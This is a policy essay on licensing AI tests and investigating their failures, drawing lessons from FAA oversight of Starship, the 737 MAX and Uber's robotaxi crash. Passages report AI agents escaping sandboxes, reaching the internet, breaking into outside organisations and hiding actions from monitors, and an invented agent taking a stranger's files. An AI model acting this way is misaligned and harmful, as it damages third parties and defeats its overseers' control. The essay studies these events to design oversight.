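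The FAA required SpaceX to investigate under a plan the agency had already approved. SpaceX led the inquiry, the FAA oversaw it, and NASA and the NTSB sent observers. SpaceX's team used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and finished its report on 21 August. In a letter of 7 September, the FAA (2023) accepted the causes and the 63 corrective actions in the report. SpaceX was to strengthen the pad, redesign hardware that could leak and catch fire, test the flight safety system further and control design changes more tightly.

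This closed the investigation but did not permit another launch, as the FAA (2023) stressed in its announcement the next day. SpaceX's licence had covered one flight, so the company had to apply for a modification and provide evidence of the fixes. The FAA would check that evidence itself, but in its letter it required proof only of the corrective actions directly tied to public safety. This division makes sense if somebody sorts the actions correctly, because a fix that protects only SpaceX's own rocket is mostly the company's responsibility.

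The second flight was on 18 November 2023, nearly seven months after the first. Both stages exploded, according to *FAA closes investigation of SpaceX's Starship rocket launch mishap, 63 fixes needed* (2023). Fixes address the causes that investigators have found, but a new vehicle can still fail in a way nobody has seen.

### Flying before the investigation ends

Starship's upper stage broke up over the Caribbean on the vehicle's seventh flight in January 2025. According to Fortune (2025), SpaceX could return to flight once it had finished its investigation and the FAA had reviewed the corrective actions. It could also ask to fly earlier if it showed that it had taken preventive measures and that the mishap had not jeopardised public safety.

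SpaceX flew Starship again in March, while the FAA's review of the January failure was still open, and the ship exploded on that flight too. *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes* (Roulette, 2025) reported that SpaceX had assured the agency it had taken 11 corrective actions. The FAA closed the January review on 31 March, when it was also overseeing a review of the March failure. Even if the two failures had different causes, the FAA had allowed a second flight over the same region before the review of the first failure was finished.

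The FAA's public-safety finding covers the equipment and procedures that failed as well as who got hurt. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA update grounds SpaceX Starship labeling failed booster landing as ‘mishap’* quotes the agency as saying that a return to flight depends on finding that "any system, process or procedure related to the mishap does not affect public safety". That finding is easy to defend when a booster lands too hard in an empty stretch of sea, but much harder after a break-up in the Caribbean. ProPublica found that the first two Starship explosions of 2025 forced pilots to change course with little or no warning, and that one plane with 283 people on board ran low on fuel. It criticised the government for never suspending Starship's licence, although the law allows this when public safety requires it.

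The FAA can also agree in advance that certain failures won't count as mishaps. For the Starship flight in May 2025, these exceptions included a hard water landing by the booster and a failure of the ship's heat shield during re-entry, according to Ex Terra's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9*. SpaceX lost both stages, and the FAA required an investigation because the exceptions didn't cover the loss of the ship. The Spokesman-Review reported that the FAA closed the case in August and named the failure of a fuel component as the probable cause.

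An AI licence could include a similar list of exceptions. The invented company expects its agent to crash copied software in a sealed simulation, and the company shouldn't have to stop the test each time that happens. An exception should cover only failures whose effects stay inside the containment, so it could never cover a break-in at someone else's server.

### Starship in 2026

Starship's twelfth flight, on 22 May 2026, was the first for a new version of the rocket. Several booster engines failed to relight, and the booster hit the Gulf of Mexico at high speed. Nobody reported injuries or damage to public property, but the FAA declared a mishap five days later and grounded the rocket. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reported that the agency would take part in every step of SpaceX's investigation and approve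 the final report. Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut* noted that the FAA could have allowed an early return to flight, as it had in 2025.

The FAA closed the investigation on 13 July, 52 days after the flight and just before the next launch. The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX clears Starship mishap probe before next test flight this week* reports that the booster had suffered heat damage during separation, that wrong settings in an engine alarm had contributed, and that SpaceX had identified four corrective actions. The ship had also lost an engine, but the FAA did not cite this as a reason for the investigation. SpaceX said it had addressed "the interconnected causes" of that fault but did not explain what they were.

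The FAA then licensed the first attempt to reach orbit, as Aviation Week's *FAA Clears SpaceX For Starship 14 Flight* (2026) reported. On 28 September the ship lost another engine on the way up. According to the company's account, reproduced in David's *SpaceX Report* (2026), the ship first followed a path that would bring it back down without another engine burn. SpaceX had placed a hold point just before the step that would be hardest to reverse, and the flight team checked the engines it still needed before sending the ship into orbit.

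The launch tower caught a ship for the first time on 14 November, at the end of the fifteenth flight, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). The booster was lost again. It ended an engine burn early after a low-fuel alarm, abandoned its return to the tower and came down offshore. SpaceX was still looking for the cause when IBTimes UK published *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. In May the booster had also cut its return burn short, partly because of a faulty alarm setting. The similarity may be a coincidence, but an official deciding on the next flight should want to know whether July's corrective actions covered the fuel alarm.

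### When the operator investigates itself

SpaceX's engineers know the rocket better than anyone at the FAA and already have the flight data. They can test a theory on spare engines the same week. An outside team would need months just to learn the design, and the NTSB took nine months to investigate the accident of SpaceShipTwo, a much simpler craft. When the company leads the investigation, the people who find the cause also have to fix it.

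SpaceX has a strong financial interest in what its investigation finds. It told investors in its share prospectus, quoted by Spaceflight Now, that its growth strategy depends on launching more often. An engineer who raises a suspected deep design fault could therefore delay the whole company. The FAA can reject a weak report, but it will struggle to notice if SpaceX never investigated a possible cause.

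SpaceX still can't fly until the FAA agrees, but how well this safeguard works depends on how much the FAA checks for itself. In 2023 the agency demanded evidence of the safety fixes before a new launch, whereas in March 2025 it appears to have relied more on SpaceX's word. Letting SpaceX fly before the FAA has seen the final report makes this worse, because the agency has less to compare the company's assurances with.

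### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's first pause came immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

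OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Besides the break-in, the company had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety framework rates "Critical".

OpenAI used the time to put untrusted code in stronger isolation, remove shared services that agents might exploit and cut standing access rights. It designed the new network controls so that one compromised job or service could not by itself provide a route to the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

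One change addressed the on-call team's mistake in June of letting the evaluation continue after an alert. Under the new procedure, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so they no longer have to prove that something is wrong before stopping it.

When OpenAI described all this on 18 August, the two-week pause was over but its largest planned training run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that many Astra jobs were also waiting to move to more secure environments, and that safety and alignment work would go first. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

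### OpenAI's pause in September

About three weeks later, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. That one error was apparently enough to defeat the August controls, which were meant to withstand a single failure. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably a misprint for 20 September, since the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

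OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to escape their isolated environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the results. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened the network, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred frontier training from the internet.

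OpenAI then decided that this was enough. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice only after the agent had got out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

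OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not question the evidence beforehand. An 11-day pause is too short for the weeks or months of outside review that METR had proposed, though it isn't too short in itself, because engineers can patch software far faster than they can rebuild a launch pad.

In September OpenAI also proposed that safety cases should precede further frontier training runs. This would be an improvement, since the developer would have to set out its claims and evidence before a run instead of explaining them afterwards. But if OpenAI also decides whether its own safety case is good enough, the restart decision remains with OpenAI, as it was on 1 October.

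### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic stopped some of its own work after finding that Claude models had broken into three organisations. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the first phase of training its next model, but did not cite a new break-in as the reason.

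| | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic's next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | A research model reached the internet | Break-ins during evaluations | A wish to improve security and alignment |
| What stopped | Jobs with code or internet tools, then some training | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | First phase of training |
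| Main changes | Isolation, monitoring and a duty to pause on serious alerts | Patches and no internet access for frontier training | Stricter checks on partners' systems promised | More than 18,000 security issues fixed, by its own count |
| Who judged them sufficient | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Restart | Job by job, with the largest run on 28 August | 1 October | Training environments after several weeks | Planned for January 2027 |

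Both companies stopped at considerable cost without being ordered to, and they published more about their failures than the law required. But Common Dreams quotes Amodei proposing independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, which suggests that even a company that has paused by itself sees a need for outside approval. The Starship record supports his proposal. Both SpaceX and OpenAI had a strong interest in resuming, but only SpaceX first had to persuade someone else that it should.

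### Whether the full cause must be known

Requiring a complete explanation before every restart would permanently stop some tests. Nobody has explained why the agents' main coordinators fell silent during the attack on Hugging Face, and the reason may never be known. A workable rule would require the developer either to establish the cause or to show that the new controls would prevent harm to outsiders under every remaining explanation.

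In the invented company's case, nobody knows whether the agent mistook the accounting firm's real server for a simulated one or knowingly took a stranger's files, which would be much more worrying. The company can restart stage 3 without knowing which, as long as the gateway holds against an agent trying to get past it. It could not justify stage 4 the same way, because the agent would have access to customers' systems with no gateway, and its intentions would matter a great deal.

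The FAA's public-safety finding also suggests when part of a test may resume early. The authority should ask whether the component that failed protects anyone outside. The company's gateway does, so stage 3 has to wait. The sealed simulation doesn't use the gateway, so it can continue during the investigation, as long as nobody disturbs the saved evidence.

### A checklist for restarting stage 3

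The checklist below assumes that the company wants to resume its test behind the filtered gateway.

| Requirement | What the company shows | What would block the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Cause established or bounded | A missing sample file sent the agent looking elsewhere, and a link-preview tool let it out | An explanation that the new controls don't cover |
| Fix tested against the original failure | The blocked tool and the second monitor each stop the agent in a rerun of 4 March | The agent finds another tool that does the same job |
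| Controls revalidated | Connection tests, logs and the five-minute stop all work on the rebuilt machines | A setting that changed after the tests |
| Earlier stages repeated if the model changed | The same weights as before, or new results from stages 1 and 2 | Retraining that the company didn't report |
| Lessons sent to other developers | A notice that describes the route without naming the victim | A notice too vague to act on |

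The company has to test its fixes separately. In the investigator's reruns, the agent took an outside file 24 times in 200 when the sample file was missing, and only twice when it was supplied. If the company supplies the file, blocks the preview tool and reruns the agent 200 times without an escape, the result is weak evidence that the block works, because the agent probably tried to leave only about twice.

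The company should instead remove the sample file again, in a sealed copy, so that the agent makes about 24 attempts. If the block stops all of them, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 12%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 attempts, or roughly 2,500 reruns. An engineer could send 300 requests by script in a few minutes, but the reruns would still be useful because the agent may think of a route that the engineer didn't.

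The federal practices of October recommend replaying the incident and recording the remaining risk. For incidents that occur during training, they also advise recovering in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect, according to National Law Review. If the company punished its agent in training for every blocked request that appeared in the logs, the agent might learn to stop making such requests, but it might also learn to keep them out of the logs.

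A retrained agent would have to go back to stage 1. This could tempt the company to fix only the network and not the agent's habit of taking files without permission. The authority can reduce that temptation by letting the original agent resume behind the repaired gateway while the retrained one works through the earlier stages. Either way, stage 3 should restart with one copy of the agent, not the ten that were running on 4 March.

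Some of the corrective actions change procedures rather than software. Because the February warning never reached the safety officer, the company could send all warnings to both the test director and the safety officer, and assign the safety officer to this test alone. An inspector could check that warnings get through by reporting a harmless invented fault and seeing whether the report reached the safety officer that day. The authority should also ask on its application form what approved websites can fetch.

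Finally, the notice to other developers must specify what to change. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but The Straits Times reports that they did not release a new version at the time. Anyone using the released version still had the flaw until OpenAI reported it. The invented company's notice should therefore name the link-preview tool, list the versions that can fetch outside files and explain how to turn that function off.

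## Who should license and who should investigate

In the invented company's case, the investigator traced part of the failure to the authority, whose application form left out an important question. An authority investigating its own approval might have missed this or been reluctant to publish it. A government that wants to license AI tests must therefore decide whether the same body should approve tests and investigate their failures, and how much of the work private firms should do.

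### Three ways to divide the work

A single agency can do both jobs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and sends its own teams to investigate serious events at them. American aviation splits the jobs between the FAA, which regulates, and the NTSB, which investigates. The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the transport department, but Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because, to investigate properly, the board might have to criticise the department's own rules and officials.

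The state can also license private auditors to check AI systems. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) outlines a proposal for "independent verification organizations", though it casts doubt on their independence. The government would set safety goals, and these licensed bodies would check whether AI systems met them. Companies that opted in would get a certificate, which would help their reputation and might bring some legal protection. The check would have to be compulsory for a test licence, because developers with risky tests have the most reason not to volunteer.

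| | One agency | Regulator and separate investigator | Licensed private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Keeps scarce specialists together | Needs two teams, though the investigator's can be small | Can pay more than a government |
| Independence | Has to judge its own approvals | The investigator can criticise the regulator | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor |
| Speed | Already knows the test when it fails | The investigator has to learn about the test first | Quick if there are enough auditors, but developers may prefer lenient ones |
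| Secrecy | One body holds the developer's secrets | Two bodies hold them, but the investigator has less to hide | Auditors may also work for competitors, and contracts may stop them publishing |

Nobody should publish a model's weights or a software flaw that attackers can still exploit, because that could endanger the public. But an agency that approved a bad test could use the rules that keep this material secret to hide its own error. A separate investigator with access to the secret material could publish the cause of the failure and leave out the details that would help an attacker.

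This is the main reason a separate investigator is worth the extra cost. The investigator could keep a small permanent staff and borrow specialists from the regulator, as long as nobody investigated a test they had helped to approve. Private auditors could still do routine checks for the regulator. It is harder to decide how much a regulator can safely delegate to them, a problem the FAA faced with Boeing.

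### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing raised the amount the software could move the tail each time it activated from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The software relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Some of the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware that Boeing had made it more powerful.

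In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

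An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found that Boeing's authorised employees had not always passed on what they knew. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

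Delegation is hard to avoid when the manufacturer employs most of the experts, as AI developers do. But the FAA had delegated so much that it could no longer tell which decisions it should have kept. An AI authority could let auditors check a developer's training records or backup drills while its own inspectors tested containment. MCAS also illustrates why a licence should lapse when an agent gains new powers or access.

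Private auditors would be more independent than Boeing's authorised staff, who depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. But the auditors would still depend on developers for business unless the authority assigned an auditor to each developer.

### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing them. Uber argued that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel. A week later, the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then trucked its cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them. Arizona required no special permit for tests with a person behind the wheel.

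On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. When the software detected the emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

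The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she had been looking at her phone. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. In its 2019 report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to watch the road. It added that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to keep them alert, and it attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture.

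The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. It recommended that the state require each company to submit an application before testing, including a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review the application. Criminal law had a narrower effect. A prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, but Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

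California's permit system might not have prevented Herzberg's death. Uber got a permit in March 2017 and tested in California too, and regulators there did not examine its software in much detail. The case is better evidence of how easily a company can move a test when a regulator objects. An AI developer could do so without moving any equipment, by running the same test in a data centre in another state.

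Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that places where complying with the rules costs less may attract AI laboratories and computing centres, and that common rules matter more for AI than for drugs because the harm can spread. But they also describe strict rules spreading. European countries long regulated drugs less strictly than the United States, then moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe stricter.

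That example is less encouraging for tests than for sales. A drug company has to satisfy the regulator wherever it wants to sell, but an AI developer can test a model in a country where it has no customers. The authority should therefore require a licence for any test that a company under its jurisdiction runs or commissions, wherever the computers are. This requirement wouldn't cover a company with no presence in the country, but it would stop a domestic developer from avoiding the need for a licence by renting foreign servers.

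### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that evaluates advanced AI, is an obvious candidate to license tests in the United States. The three main bills in Congress would put the regulator in the same department. But CAISSI's independence came into question in November 2026. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cited two anonymous former government officials as saying CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

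A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials were planned to move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, its science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

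Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. Neither article describes a finding that officials changed. But CAISSI had stopped publishing its evaluations, so outsiders would struggle to notice such a change. By August, Congress was asking why it had stopped.

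The centre also lacks stable leadership. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, which is less than Third Way's figure of $15 million and about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

CAISSI was not fully independent before these changes either. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that it works through voluntary agreements with developers and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She proposes a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and stable funding, to test AI systems and publish the results. Such institutes could advise a licensing authority without depending on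 the White House or the developers.

Elected officials should decide how much risk the public will accept, but not whether a particular company's gateway is secure, especially if that company supports their opponents. A licensing body should have a head with a fixed term, publish the reasons for its decisions and be open to challenge in court. Congress should establish the investigator by statute, outside the Commerce Department.

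### Objections that mainly concern releases

Carpenter and Ezell question whether a drug-style system can work for AI. Under approval regulation, as they define it, a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. This approach works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, see that trials are happening and measure well-known dangers, such as liver damage, in large groups of patients. But customers can alter an AI model after approval, and nobody has established reliable indicators that a model could cause a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of indicators and the difficulty of enforcing the rules perhaps the greatest obstacles.

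They don't conclude that approval is impossible. American drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to block most new drugs, and took its modern form over decades as science and law developed. They also acknowledge that learning gradually is dangerous if the worst accident comes early.

Their objection is much stronger for a release than for a test. An authority approving a release has to predict what millions of people will do with a model and what others will build from it. An authority approving stage 3 of the invented company's test has to judge 1,000 runs, which take place on known machines, behind a gateway the authority can check, and stop by a fixed date. The objection becomes strong for a test too if a very capable agent might defeat the containment.

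Like Anderljung and colleagues, Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of controls before release, on large training runs or on the data centres that hold the models.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, would rather have the government oversee companies than approve individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under a bill then before California's governor. The paper proposes regulating developers that spend above a certain amount on research or computing. Regulators could then consider all of a developer's activities, including how it protects its research secrets and watches for sabotage by staff.

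Ball's essay *Leviathan Waking*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds a political argument prompted by the June export order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. He thinks politics is a reasonably good way to decide what is fair, but a bad way to settle technical questions such as how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. The officials who assessed Fable had little time or technical context and were already hostile to Anthropic. Ball wants competing private bodies to answer the technical questions under public supervision, an idea he takes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

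In a later essay, Ball suggested that the government certify independent auditors, much as it licenses accountants, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. The auditors would check whether each developer follows its own published safety plans. Ball was about to join OpenAI at the time, though he said the views were his own.

Accountancy is a mixed precedent. Arthur Andersen was a licensed auditor when its client Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress then created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, so licensed auditors didn't remove the need for a capable regulator.

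Ball's objection to compute thresholds doesn't apply to a test licence based on what an agent can reach. Overseeing the company helps with things such as staff training and internal warnings, but an annual audit can't show whether somebody left a connection open on a given day.

Ball treats escapes during testing as a separate problem. *Liability for misuse of models* quotes him as accepting that OpenAI should probably be liable if a model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he also objects that under the government's informal control over releases, nobody knows what a company must do to get approval. A licensing law could answer much of this objection by requiring written reasons and allowing appeals, as Ball notes the FDA's rules do.

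American constitutional law is a further obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. The law is unsettled. In 1996 a federal court in California treated encryption software as speech, but the Supreme Court never ruled on the case. Ball hopes for cases that would go further. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by Zvi, quotes him asking which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

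Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system for releases if it has proper procedural safeguards. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to clearly authorise licensing. Ball and a Lawfare host also discussed why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting before release.

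A test licence should be easier to defend than either, because it would restrict an action, such as connecting an agent to other people's computers, and leave the developer free to publish its ideas. It could still become harder to defend if the authority made it conditional on keeping the results secret. The authority should ask a developer to withhold only narrow details, such as a flaw that attackers could use before it was fixed.

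### Objections that also apply to tests

A licence can protect large companies from competitors. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* argues that Anthropic could end up with the licensing system it has long wanted. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with a few large companies, because a regulator can watch them more easily. Suppose an application costs $400,000 in staff time and insurance. That is 4% of revenue for a start-up with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.002% for a developer with $20 billion.

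The best reply is to exempt most tests. The start-up could run sealed simulations without a licence, and the authority could charge small companies lower fees or provide a secure test network for them to share. The authority shouldn't relax the containment rules for small companies, because their agents can do as much damage to someone else's server. Small companies would still be at a disadvantage, but less than if every release needed a licence.

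A shortage of experts is harder to solve. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's chief executive, guesses that the United States has about 500 top AI researchers, and doubts they would leave the laboratories to audit them. The shortage affects private auditors as well as the government. By contrast, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

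A test authority would need network engineers to check gateways and shutdown drills, and they are much easier to hire than 500 leading researchers. Suppose the authority receives 60 applications a year, each covering a programme of tests, and spends 200 hours on each. That is 12,000 hours of work, enough for eight inspectors working 1,500 hours a year. If each application took 1,800 hours, about as long as the licence changes that overwhelmed the FAA, the authority would need 72 inspectors. Simple forms and a narrow definition of a licensed test would therefore matter as much as the budget.

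Fees can also help fund the licensing authority. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews so that it could hire more staff. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Critics worry that the fees make the agency too eager to please the companies that pay them. An AI authority should therefore receive its fees whether or not it grants a licence, and Congress should fund the investigator separately.

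Delay costs a developer more at release than before an internal test. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that developers have only a few months to profit from a model before competitors catch up, so each week of waiting threatens their business. Delaying an internal test also costs money, and it can delay the release if the test has to come first. But a developer can apply for a license while still preparing the test, and continue sealed work while it waits.

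Finally, if American developers need permission and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead without making the world safer. This is a serious objection to long waits and outright bans, and to slow approval of releases, which can drive away a company's customers. It is weaker against a licence that takes two weeks and mainly requires a developer to prove that its agent can't escape. A foreign company's recklessness doesn't make an American test any safer for the people exposed to it, and a model that escapes or is stolen may help a foreign rival.
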